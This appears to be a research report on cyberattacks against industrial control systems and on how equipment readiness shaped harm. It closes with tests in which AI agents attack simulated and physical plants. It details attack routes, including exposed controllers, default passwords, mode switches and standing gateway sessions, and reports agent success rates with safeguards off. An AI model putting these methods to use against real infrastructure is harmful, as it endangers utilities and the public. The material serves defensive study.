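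The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They damaged devices that carried commands from the control room to the substations, so that recovering an operator's computer would not restore remote control. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges". They also wiped computers, flooded call centres with automated calls, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. An intruder who can change the state of equipment can disable the defenders' tools as well as activate dangerous ones. Two months later, according to CISA, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

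Accounts differ on how many substations the attack affected. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 taken offline and think the true number is higher. They also cite a notice from one company that lists 30 of its own. Whitehead and colleagues give a figure of more than 50, but they count substations that operators could not regain remote control of, which may include some that never lost power. The US investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS staff did see some of the forensic data and rated the claim of a cyberattack as confirmed.

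CISA's advice afterwards came close to making connections dormant by default. It said operators should control remote access and limit its duration, using a procedure similar to "lock out, tag out", in which a worker physically locks a machine's power off before repairing it. CISA also advised against permanent connections for equipment suppliers. Where outsiders only need to see data, it preferred one-way transmission hardware to a software setting labelled "read only". SANS and E-ISAC similarly suggested connections that close automatically after a set period.

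Both measures would have given an intruder fewer chances to steal a remote session, but neither would have protected a breaker during an authorised one. If an intruder can wait six months, the number of chances matters less than whether anyone looks for the intruder in the meantime.

### Ukraine, 2016: a timer and a possible trap for the repair crews

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation belonging to Ukraine's national grid company, Ukrenergo, lost power, cutting supply to part of Kyiv and the surrounding region. This time the switching was done by malware called CRASHOVERRIDE, the first publicly known program designed to disrupt an electricity grid. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the operation from logs and recovered files.

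The attackers had been in the control network since the start of December. They placed CRASHOVERRIDE on computers that could already communicate with the breakers, where it waited until a preset time. One sample contained the date of the outage, and another contained a date three days later. While it waited, the malware was idle in the strict sense, meaning powered and connected. It needed no further message from its makers to start, so cutting the company's outside connections in those last hours would not have stopped it.

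CRASHOVERRIDE had a narrower reach than the people who had opened breakers by hand a year earlier. It needed a module that matched the equipment's communication protocol and, in most cases, a list of targets prepared in advance. It could not reach equipment that its makers had missed while exploring the network.

Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the head of Ukrenergo, is quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) as saying that staff switched the equipment to manual, began restoring power 30 minutes later, and had restored it in full within an hour and a quarter. CRASHOVERRIDE also contained a component for wiping computers, which was due to run two hours after the malware began switching equipment. By Kovalchuk's figures, customers had power again before it ran.

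In 2016 the crews had one substation to restore, instead of several dozen spread across three regions as in 2015. That alone could explain the shorter outage, though the utilities may also have learned from 2015.

Dragos later argued that the blackout caused by the 2016 attack was probably only a first step towards physical destruction. It found that CRASHOVERRIDE had also tried to disable protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and trip breakers before a transformer or line is damaged. The Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* describes the suspected plan, in which engineers would hurry to re-energise the substation by hand, without working relays, and could overload the equipment themselves.

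If this was the plan, it failed because the malware sent its messages for the relays to the wrong addresses, and the operators may have restored power before the relay attack could take effect anyway. Dragos inferred the attackers' intention from the malware's components and the order in which they ran, and nobody has questioned the attackers to confirm it. Whatever they intended, manual switching is a good fallback only while the protective relays are working, and a crew that checks the relays before closing a breaker will restore power more slowly.

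### Triton: a key left in the program position

A 2017 attack on a plant in the Middle East targeted its safety controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes the malware, better known as Triton, which could replace the logic in a Triconex safety controller. An attacker who succeeded could leave a plant running without a working safety system.

The safety controller that Triton attacked was running, as safety controllers must. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that its key switch was in program mode and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against standard practice. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, states that the malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network and the key in the program position. Of the six cases, Triton is the clearest one in which a different readiness state,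 achievable with almost no effort or expense, would have changed the outcome.

The attackers never gained control of the process itself through the safety system. According to the US government's analysis, quoted by SecurityWeek, safety systems do not directly control a process, so a degraded one will not make a correctly working plant malfunction. Serious harm would have required a second fault at the same time, or a second attack on the ordinary controllers.

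The safety system shut the plant down. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* dates the attack to 4 August 2017 and reports that experts from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, and the consultancy ARC Advisory Group believed the controller worked as designed. Schneider Electric doubted that the attackers had wanted a shutdown. Its representative told Control Global, in *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed without the shutdown.

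The plant went to a safe state because its designers had set it to stop when a fault occurred. That default suits a process that is safer at rest, but it would be a poor choice for the Ukrainian substations, where the outage itself was the harm. After the stop, recovery depended partly on trust in the safety controller, since nobody could safely restart the process while the controller's program might still contain an intruder's changes. Schneider Electric learned within hours that its customer's safety system was affected, and investigated with the owner, the security company FireEye and the US government.

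However, Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on chemical plant security, interpreted the government's analysis as showing that the malware could subvert the key's protection. This is compatible with ICS-CERT's advisory if the key must be open for the malware to get in but no longer restricts it afterwards. It is another reason to follow the official 2026 advice to check the program before turning the key to run.

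### Poland, 2025: generation continued but remote control did not

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, coordinated attacks in Poland damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of Poland's national incident response teams, found that every farm it examined had a remote-access device exposed to the internet. The attackers had gained administrator rights on these devices, which let them reach equipment in the substations connecting the farms to the grid.

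These substations normally have no staff. A small computer called a remote terminal unit passes readings and commands between the site and the distribution company. The attackers disabled these units, so the distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating because they were already running under local control and did not need new commands.

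Whether generation continues through such an attack depends on the attackers as well as the equipment. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interrupting generation, but it calculated that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. In two cases the attackers also disabled devices that protect and control the substation, so generation continued less safely, without one layer of protection. Restoring remote control meant repairing or replacing equipment that no longer started.

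The same day, attackers tried to erase computers at a large heat-and-power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Security software detected the malware altering decoy files and halted it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. A second attempt also failed. Readiness played little part, because the computers were running and ran the attackers' commands until the security software blocked them.

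A smaller heat-and-power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to a loss of service. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers moved from a wind farm to the plant through a private mobile data network that a distribution company used to communicate with its equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement is common in Poland and recommended that plants treat such networks as untrusted.

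The plant's controllers were running and accepted remote commands to stop. The attackers stopped several of them and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting them or changing their programs. A steam turbine and the plant's process-water treatment system shut down. The attackers had in effect made the owner's controllers human-gated, while holding the passwords themselves.

Staff instead returned the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups, starting at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the disruption began. This was risky because the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10 and could in principle have stopped the controllers again. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity. It helped that backups existed and that staff could get to the controllers, since the attackers had also changed settings on ten network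 devices to delay the repair.

### The cases compared

| Case | State of the equipment | What the attacker or worm could command | What limited the harm | Loss and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Reactor off; monitoring computers running | No plant equipment; the worm only added network traffic | Analog backup, separate safety systems, reactor already off | Two monitoring systems down for hours |
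| Stuxnet | Air-gapped from outside; centrifuges running inside | Centrifuge speeds, through instructions set in advance | Narrow choice of target | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges; Iran replaced them |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers and dispatch software running, with standing remote access | Breakers in dozens of substations | Operators cut remote control; crews switched by hand | About 225,000 customers without power for up to 6 hours |
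| Ukraine, 2016 | Breakers under remote control; malware waiting on a timer | Breakers its makers had prepared for | One site affected; relay attack failed; crews switched by hand | Full supply back within 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controller running, connected, key in program position | Safety logic, though not the process itself | Plant tripped to a safe state | Unplanned downtime |
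| Poland, wind and solar farms, 2025 | Generating under local control; substations connected and without staff | Substation equipment, including remote terminal units | Local operation continued; attackers did not stop generation | Remote control lost; no generation lost |
| Poland, smaller heat-and-power plant, 2025 | Controllers running and accepting remote stop commands | Several controllers and network devices | Staff reset controllers and reloaded backups | Short outage of a turbine; customers unaffected |

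In most of these cases, the state of some piece of equipment affected how much harm occurred, though often it was not the equipment the attackers had targeted. The loss of a display mattered less because the reactor was off. Operators used manual controls to end two blackouts. The Triton attackers could proceed only because a key was in the position they needed. The farms in Poland are weaker evidence because the attackers may have been able to stop generation but did something else.

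Stuxnet is the main case against relying on dormancy. The plant had a real air gap, but the attackers' instructions crossed it because people routinely did. An air gap that files cross every week is better understood as a slow connection. The plant also shows that malware can carry commands without a live link. Overlooking this would matter equally for CRASHOVERRIDE, whose instructions were set before the night of the blackout.

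Attackers benefited from having time to prepare before each incident, but once it began, time helped the defenders. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers had been in the network for 11 days. In the invented utility, where staff open each of 50 key switches for one hour a month, an intruder with 11 days of access would find about 18 of them open at some point. The visible part of these attacks is much shorter, and a gate that would stop an attacker for an hour may not stop one who has weeks to explore the network beforehand.

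### What incident histories leave out

When a locked controller blocks a new program, usually nobody reports it, so most published cases are ones in which the protection was missing or failed. Suppose ten investigations all find the key in the program position, which leaves the controller unlocked. Locked controllers may have blocked ninety other attacks, or nobody may ever have attacked one. The ten reports would be the same either way, so we can learn from them how an unlocked controller contributed to harm, but not how often locking stops an attack.

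Failed attempts are occasionally reported, usually in investigations of attacks that succeeded elsewhere. Three other organisations in Ukraine had intruders in 2015 but suffered no operational effects. At some Polish wind farms, operator computers with a different administrator password were undamaged, and at the smaller heat-and-power plant the attackers could not get into the main firewall. Most of these attempts failed because of hardening or because the attackers' preparation fell short. One Ukrainian company saved a substation by cutting off remote access, which is the closest the six cases come to a recorded success for dormancy, but the attack was already under way when it did so.

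Even successful attacks can go unrecognised. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance, and its staff first blamed a contractor's engineers. CERT Polska opened an investigation only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Resetting the controllers had restored the plant quickly but deleted their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Without those other attacks, the plant might have recorded the incident as an engineer's mistake. The Triton malware would probably have stayed hidden too if the plant it infected had not tripped.

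Ordinary faults can also be mistaken for cyberattacks. SANS staff were privately sceptical at first about the 2015 attack, because companies with reliability problems sometimes blame unrelated malware. The 2021 case at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, should not count as evidence, because officials have disputed whether an intruder was involved.

The reporting bias works both for and against dormancy. When a locked key stops an attack and nobody reports it, dormancy looks less effective than it is. But investigators also have more to study when an attack is large, new or politically important, and damage from a system that failed to wake when needed may be recorded only in an ordinary equipment log, which would hide a harm of dormancy. The number of missing cases of either kind is unknown, so the six incidents are best used to study how state affected events, not to estimate a rate.

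People were responsible for all six incidents. In 2015 they operated the breakers directly, and in the other cases they wrote the programs, some of which later acted alone. Slammer reached Davis-Besse by copying itself indiscriminately, not because its author chose the plant. CERT Polska believes that a large language model probably wrote a function in the file-destroying malware used against the Polish manufacturer, because of its unusual coding style and nonsensical comments. The function was slower than simply overwriting the whole file. If a model was used, it wrote code and did not direct the attack.

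An AI agent's timing and mistakes might differ from those in these incidents. The attackers in Ukraine spent months preparing for an hour of switching. CRASHOVERRIDE sent messages to the wrong addresses and could not detect the error. In Poland, the attackers' partly automated process abandoned a whole section of a network when it failed on one device. An agent that could recognise such an error and try again would have had a larger reachable set with the same equipment in the same state.

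## Field observation: exposed controllers and the 2026 attacks on US water systems

Case reports begin with damage, so they leave out equipment that nobody attacked. Internet scans can find that equipment if it is online. A scanning company sends a short enquiry to a very large number of internet addresses and records the replies. Many industrial controllers identify themselves when they reply. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026), a report by a scanning company, explains that the reply gives the controller's model and firmware version without a login. A controller that replies is powered and connected, so it is at least idle.

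### What the scans count

Three companies counted Rockwell Automation controllers in this way in 2026. Censys published a second count in its *CISA Alert* on the day that US agencies warned the water sector about attacks. Forescout, an industrial security company, searched Shodan, a public index of connected devices. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) also used Shodan, on behalf of the security company Flare, and investigated why the totals disagree.

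| Date in 2026 | Source | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Censys | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| 30 July | Censys | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| 3 August | Forescout | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| July to early August | Cheek | Not counted | 1,512 at one time; 2,810 over a month |

More than 70% of the US controllers that Forescout found were on mobile phone networks. Censys infers that most such devices are at field sites such as pump stations, with a cellular modem as their only internet connection. Controllers from other manufacturers are exposed too, including 4,117 from one Siemens series that Censys found in July, mostly in southern and central Europe.

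These totals are counts of internet addresses, and Cheek found that they overstate the number of sites in several ways. One site often has several devices on neighbouring addresses. After grouping neighbours in a sample of 434 US addresses, Cheek estimated that the 2,945 addresses in the July count represent about 1,900 installations. This is approximate because the sample was not random. In roughly a third of cases, the device at the address was a modem passing messages to a controller behind it. Some of the "controllers" were decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, including 42 on rented cloud servers that all reported the same serial number.

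Scans also miss some equipment. Some older Rockwell controllers use a different protocol, and a separate search found 41 of them in the United States, 34 of which were absent from the main data. Outside scans cannot detect controllers on private mobile networks. These controllers are still at risk, since the attackers in the 2025 Polish incident moved between sites over a private network of this kind.

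Many controllers also seem to go on and off the internet. Cheek found 1,512 at one time but 2,810 over a month. He ruled out address changes as the explanation because only 28 of 2,623 devices had changed address. Gaps in the index's coverage could account for part of the difference. If the links are intermittent, an agent that searched for a month would find nearly twice as many controllers as one that searched once. A utility that checks its own addresses once and finds nothing may have checked while the link was down.

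This also makes short-term trends hard to interpret. Censys's US count fell by 24% between April and July, after a federal warning to disconnect controllers, but Cheek notes that two snapshots cannot distinguish repairs from links that happened to be down. The longer decline is better evidence of improvement. Forescout reports that the number of exposed controllers worldwide fell by 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026.

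None of the companies reported the position of any controller's mode switch, so their counts combine controllers that would accept a new program from an outsider with controllers that would reject it. An outsider could directly test whether a controller would accept a new program only by trying to change the controller, which would be an intrusion. Cheek also could not determine whether a password protected a device or what equipment it controlled. The total is best understood as the number of places where an outsider can get a reply, and the number where an outsider could do damage is smaller by an unknown amount.

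A utility can check the position of its own switches. Efficient Plant (2024), a trade magazine, reports an industry security alliance's recommendation that operators keep controllers in run mode and receive an alarm whenever one leaves it.

### From the April advisory to the July attacks

Attacks on exposed controllers began well before 2026. Starting in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices of another make, some of them at US water utilities. On 20 March 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) repeated earlier advice to disconnect its controllers from the internet, citing possible attacks.

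On 7 April 2026, the FBI and five other agencies issued a warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A), which described disruptions in water, energy and local government since at least March. The attackers had copied the files that hold controllers' programs and settings and altered the data on operators' screens. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The agencies told owners to disconnect exposed controllers and put mode switches in the run position.

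An update on 22 July extended the warning to Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers and reported more serious tampering. According to the FBI, the attackers loaded a program at one US victim that kept the plant's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing.

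Four days later, water utilities began to report failures. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes one in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people. An operator arrived on a Monday morning and found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while it drew on a local storage tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

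Attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems. Forescout reports that the affected equipment in Plymouth was at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, all connected by mobile network. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. Utilities in Michigan, New Jersey and South Dakota also reported problems.

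On 30 July the FBI and EPA reported incidents since 27 July at utilities in at least seven states. The attackers had reached internet-facing Rockwell controllers, changed their network addresses and set passwords on them. Utilities could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases also lost its function. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) reported the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and that some of the modems involved might be missing from utilities' records.

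News outlets soon reported a higher figure, at least 12 states, which Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* traces to ABC News. Forescout credits that figure to the FBI and EPA, but the agencies' notice gives seven.

CISA gave a federal count of the attacks in guidance dated 21 August. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), the agency had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, most often through controllers wired directly to a cellular modem. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, adds that many had no firewall or gateway in front of them. The figure counts systems that attackers targeted, as Abdullahi (2026) points out in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, although headlines reported it as 100 utilities.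 One utility may own several of these systems, and some attempts may have failed. No later federal count appears to have replaced this one.

### Why some pumps stopped

A changed address or password should not by itself stop a pump. The controller keeps executing its program even if the control room can no longer contact it, just as the Polish wind farms kept generating after they lost their remote connection. An anonymous analyst, cyberwarrior76, in *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, noticed that the official notices therefore do not explain the loss of pressure, and suggested three possible causes:

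- The attackers took controllers out of run mode, which stopped their programs.
- They altered the programs. The FBI and EPA mention at least one organisation that found unexpected changes at several sites.
- The pumps depended on the network. If a controller needs a tank reading from another site and the reading stops arriving, a poorly designed program may stop the pump.

These are inferences, and different sites may have had different causes, each calling for a different remedy. A switch in the run position would block a remote mode change or a new program. It would not help a pump that stops whenever its connection fails, and disconnecting that pump's controller from the internet without redesigning the program could itself stop the pump.

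The damage also depended on what each utility had in reserve. Braham had water in a tank and people who could run the pump by hand, so the failure of its controller caused only a few hours of inconvenience. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test standby systems routinely. These preparations matter when attackers target controllers, because locking the owner out of a controller also removes the owner's quickest means of repair.

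Many sites may have failed together because they were built alike. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network setups supplied by outside contractors, and warned that an attacker who succeeded against one of a contractor's customers could do the same to others. In the invented utility with 100 pump controllers, spreading out the updates kept most switches closed at any moment. A contractor who leaves every customer's controller in the same open state exposes them all at once, even if the customers have no connection with one another.

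### Attribution and the question of AI

Officials publicly attributed only the first part of the campaign. In the April advisory and its July update, they blamed a group affiliated with Iran. When McLaughlin reported in mid-August on the attacks that began on 26 July, the government had not said publicly who was behind them, and it still had not when Abdullahi reported on them two weeks later. No group had claimed responsibility. Federal officials suspected Iran, and an unnamed expert told McLaughlin of intelligence linking the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard.

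Forescout found similarities between the two sets of attacks but no confirmed link. The anonymous analyst argues that they were separate campaigns, partly because they involved different models of controller. That argument is now weaker. In July the FBI and EPA named only the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, but by 18 September Rockwell Automation (2026) had added the Micro820 and Micro850 to its own notice about the attacks. The April advisory had already listed the Micro850 as a target. Shared equipment does not establish that the same people were responsible, since two separate groups could have searched for whatever controllers were exposed.

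No published evidence shows that the attackers used AI. The federal advisories do not mention it, and the attacks as officials describe them would not have required it. The FBI and EPA say the attackers turned passwords on, which suggests that at least some controllers had none before. Those controllers took commands from whoever contacted them, so any AI agent with an internet connection could have reached them too. Controlled tests would be needed to show whether an agent could make use of that access.

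### The official remedy as a change of readiness

The agencies advise owners to disconnect the controller from the public internet, keep its switch in the run position, move the switch only for an update, and check the program before turning it back. These four steps limit who can command the controller and when, but they don't repair anything in it. The agencies also recommend ordinary hardening, such as passwords and patches.

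Disconnecting the controller from the internet has the widest effect, because strangers online can no longer send it any commands. Staff who need remote access go through a gateway that checks their identity and records their actions. This replaces the direct connection with a wake path that has an extra step, but an agent with a valid staff login could still complete it.

The main difficulty is finding the connections. Contractors installed some of the modems, and CISA warns that even utilities with mature security may have no record of them. At Davis-Besse in 2003, the worm also got in through a contractor's link that plant staff didn't know about. Cheek adds that securing a controller achieves little if a modem still forwards messages to it, so owners have to check both devices.

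The switch is a narrower measure. The FBI and EPA say that in the run position it blocks unauthorised changes to a controller's logic, configuration and firmware. Censys calls it the one control that a remote command cannot override. According to Rockwell Automation's instructions, the "switch" on the MicroLogix models is a setting on a small built-in keypad and screen. A person therefore still has to go to the controller to change it.

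A controller left in the remote position accepts new programs for all 730 hours of a month, while one that staff unlock only for a single hour-long update accepts them for one hour. The utility can still take readings and send ordinary commands remotely, but every program update requires a visit. A small utility may find that easier to accept than losing the connection altogether.

| What an outsider attempts | Exposed, switch in remote | Exposed, switch in run | Behind a gateway, switch in run |
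|---|---|---|---|
| Load a new program | Possible, unless a password prevents it | Blocked | Blocked, even with a staff login |
| Change the address or password | Possible, unless a password prevents it | Blocked according to the official advice, though models may differ | The same, and a stranger cannot reach the controller |
| Change a set point or stop a pump through the existing program | Possible | Possible | Possible only with access through the gateway |
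| Benefit from a program altered earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows a serious gap, because an intruder who reaches an operator's screen can give the same commands as the operator. In April, Censys found remote desktop software exposed on 453 of its 5,219 addresses, or about 9%, and noted that this software can lead directly to operators' screens. The switch also does not protect the modem, so somebody who disables the modem can still cut off the control room.

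The switch may not prevent copying either. Rockwell describes run mode as preventing changes to the program but does not say whether it prevents reading it. The attackers in the first part of the campaign copied program files before they altered any. An intruder could study a locked controller's program and use that knowledge later, when staff unlock the controller for an update.

The last row shows why the agencies added the program check in July. If a utility locks in an altered program, its engineers must visit the site to replace it. The FBI advises comparing the running program with a known good copy and checking that backups are clean before restoring them.

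That check requires a good copy. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, advises utilities to keep their own copy in a secure place so that a contractor does not hold the only one. If 30 customers of one contractor need the same help in the same week, waiting for a backup could take longer than the visit.

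The checks also require staff that small utilities may not have. McLaughlin quotes one of two operators at a Vermont utility, who described himself as the only door between the Iranians and the town's water. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told her that he had kept remote technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. His system needs no switch or gateway, but someone has to be at the plant to operate it.

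### How much the switch protects

The FBI, the EPA and CISA all describe attackers reaching controllers that were exposed to the internet. This is strong evidence that the exposure gave attackers access, and it directly supports removing it. The evidence on the mode switch is much weaker, because no agency has published the switch positions of the controllers that attackers changed, or of those they tried and failed to change.

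The 100 or so targeted systems equal about 5% of the roughly 1,900 exposed US installations, but the two counts cover different sets of sites, so this is not a rate of attack. The 1,900 include factories and other non-water sites, and exclude other makes of controller. The 100 include failed attempts and may include other makes. Even a sound rate would not explain why the remaining sites escaped. Their switches may have been in the run position, they may have had passwords, or the attackers may never have contacted them.

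An invented example shows which figures are missing. Suppose attackers contact 1,000 exposed controllers, of which 200 are in the run position, and succeed in changing 100. If 20 of those 100 were in the run position, the attackers succeeded against 10% of the controllers in that position and 10% of the rest, so the switch made no difference. If only 2 of the 100 were in the run position, the attackers succeeded against 1% of the controllers in that position and about 12% of the rest. The published record fits either result. The manufacturer's account of what run mode blocks makes the second far more plausible, but that inference rests on how the device works rather than on field observation.

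Knowing the switch positions would still leave some doubt about whether the switch protects controllers. A utility that keeps its controllers in run mode is probably also more careful about passwords and modems, so its controllers would do better even if the switch did nothing. Investigators would need to compare controllers that have similar connections and passwords but different switch positions.

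The list of victims is also incomplete, and the missing ones are probably not a random sample. The anonymous analyst describes a Georgia utility that recorded its failure as an ordinary pump fault for seven days before reclassifying it as a possible attack. Utilities without monitoring or outside help are less likely to recheck such faults. Their controllers may also be left exposed more often, in which case the known victims would make the typical switch look better managed than it is. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector, which the federal count of water systems would not cover.

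Some of the missing information would have been easy to collect. According to the analyst, the manufacturer's procedure for a MicroLogix 1400 with an unknown password involves removing the battery to clear the memory, so someone has to be at the controller and could write down its mode first. A few hundred such notes, together with the same reading from exposed controllers that were unharmed, would allow a first estimate of how much protection the mode switch gives.

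## Controlled tests: AI agents on industrial networks

In laboratory tests, the strongest AI models can operate industrial equipment when they have access like that of the July 2026 attackers and nearly everything on the network is switched on and connected. No published test appears to have measured how much less they could do if some of the equipment were off, locked or waiting for a person to act.

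### The Cooling Tower range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its Cooling Tower range puts an industrial control system behind ordinary office IT. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete seven steps.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and the best run completed three. The models improved much faster on The Last Ones, a 32-step range that simulates a corporate network. With the same amount of computing, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

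In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the IT sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of Cooling Tower. Both failures are therefore evidence about office networks, since neither model got far enough to test the control system behind them.

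AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and raised its score on The Last Ones to 6 out of 10. An operator's April assessment that no AI could get through a network like this would have been wrong within weeks, even though nothing had changed at the plant. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

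Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at a rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one.

The agent could retry freely in these tests because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. If each failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of leading defenders to shut the agent out for good, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 46%, even with unlimited attempts. It is reasonable to assume that failures attract attention. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated company networks and found that the agents left warning signals when they faced defences, though results varied a lot from run to run.

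Newer models succeed more consistently. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

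Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, so it does not directly update the Cooling Tower result. But it suggests that the IT steps that stopped models in April would now stop few of the strongest models. It also tests hardening more than readiness, since it applied stronger controls to a live network. Those controls kept one model out completely but did not keep two others out at all.

### Booz Allen's model factory

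Booz Allen, an American technology company that works for the military and industry, has tested agents on physical equipment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes the company's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, which stands in for a manufacturing plant. The laboratory has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. It had no connection to outside networks. Booz Allen gave the agents the network's address ranges, but no engineering documents or guidance on OT.

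The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In another run, a model went from the perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, measures this time from the compromise of the perimeter, so it probably excludes any earlier work to get in from outside. The figure comes from a single run, so it shows what is possible and may be faster than is typical.

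The state of the equipment helped the models. One gateway held live, logged-in sessions to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could command all 14 at once. This standing access put the controllers in the agent's reachable set as soon as the agent controlled the gateway. Closing the sessions when nobody needed them would have helped only if reopening one required something the gateway could not supply by itself, such as a person's approval.

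A protective relay was sending a request every second to a device that never answered. A model recognised the relay as safety equipment and identified the unanswered requests as a possible way to gain control of it. Someone at a real plant could remove this risk by disabling the unused connection, if they knew it was there.

The models could also recover from mistakes. One of them changed the wrong copy of an operator display, saw that the control room screens had not changed, and then found the right copy. CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv, could not do this. Anthropic noticed a simple form of this ability in summer 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 switched methods after a tool that researchers had given it stopped working.

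Firewalls, separate network zones and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but Pogorelec reports that the models often found another route. In the industrial equipment, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote start of the motor. That setting is the closest thing to a mode switch in any of these tests. Since the models met every objective, they must have bypassed the setting, succeeded on a different run, or had an objective that did not depend on starting that motor. These explanations have very different implications for how useful a local setting is.

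Weak hardening also helped the models. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. If Booz Allen had changed the passwords, the models would therefore have achieved less, even with every device still running.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security assessments for industrial plants, and according to ExecutiveBiz, the company launched a product for misdirecting attacking AI agents alongside an earlier report on the threat. Booz Allen also built the plant and chose the objectives. AISI has no product to sell. Its Cooling Tower and Zero Energy results make Booz Allen's result easier to believe, but neither involved real machinery.

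### Tests of planning and of help for human attackers

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether models could plan an attack on an industrial system, but did not have them carry it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a particular objective.

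| Models, which Frenos did not name | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

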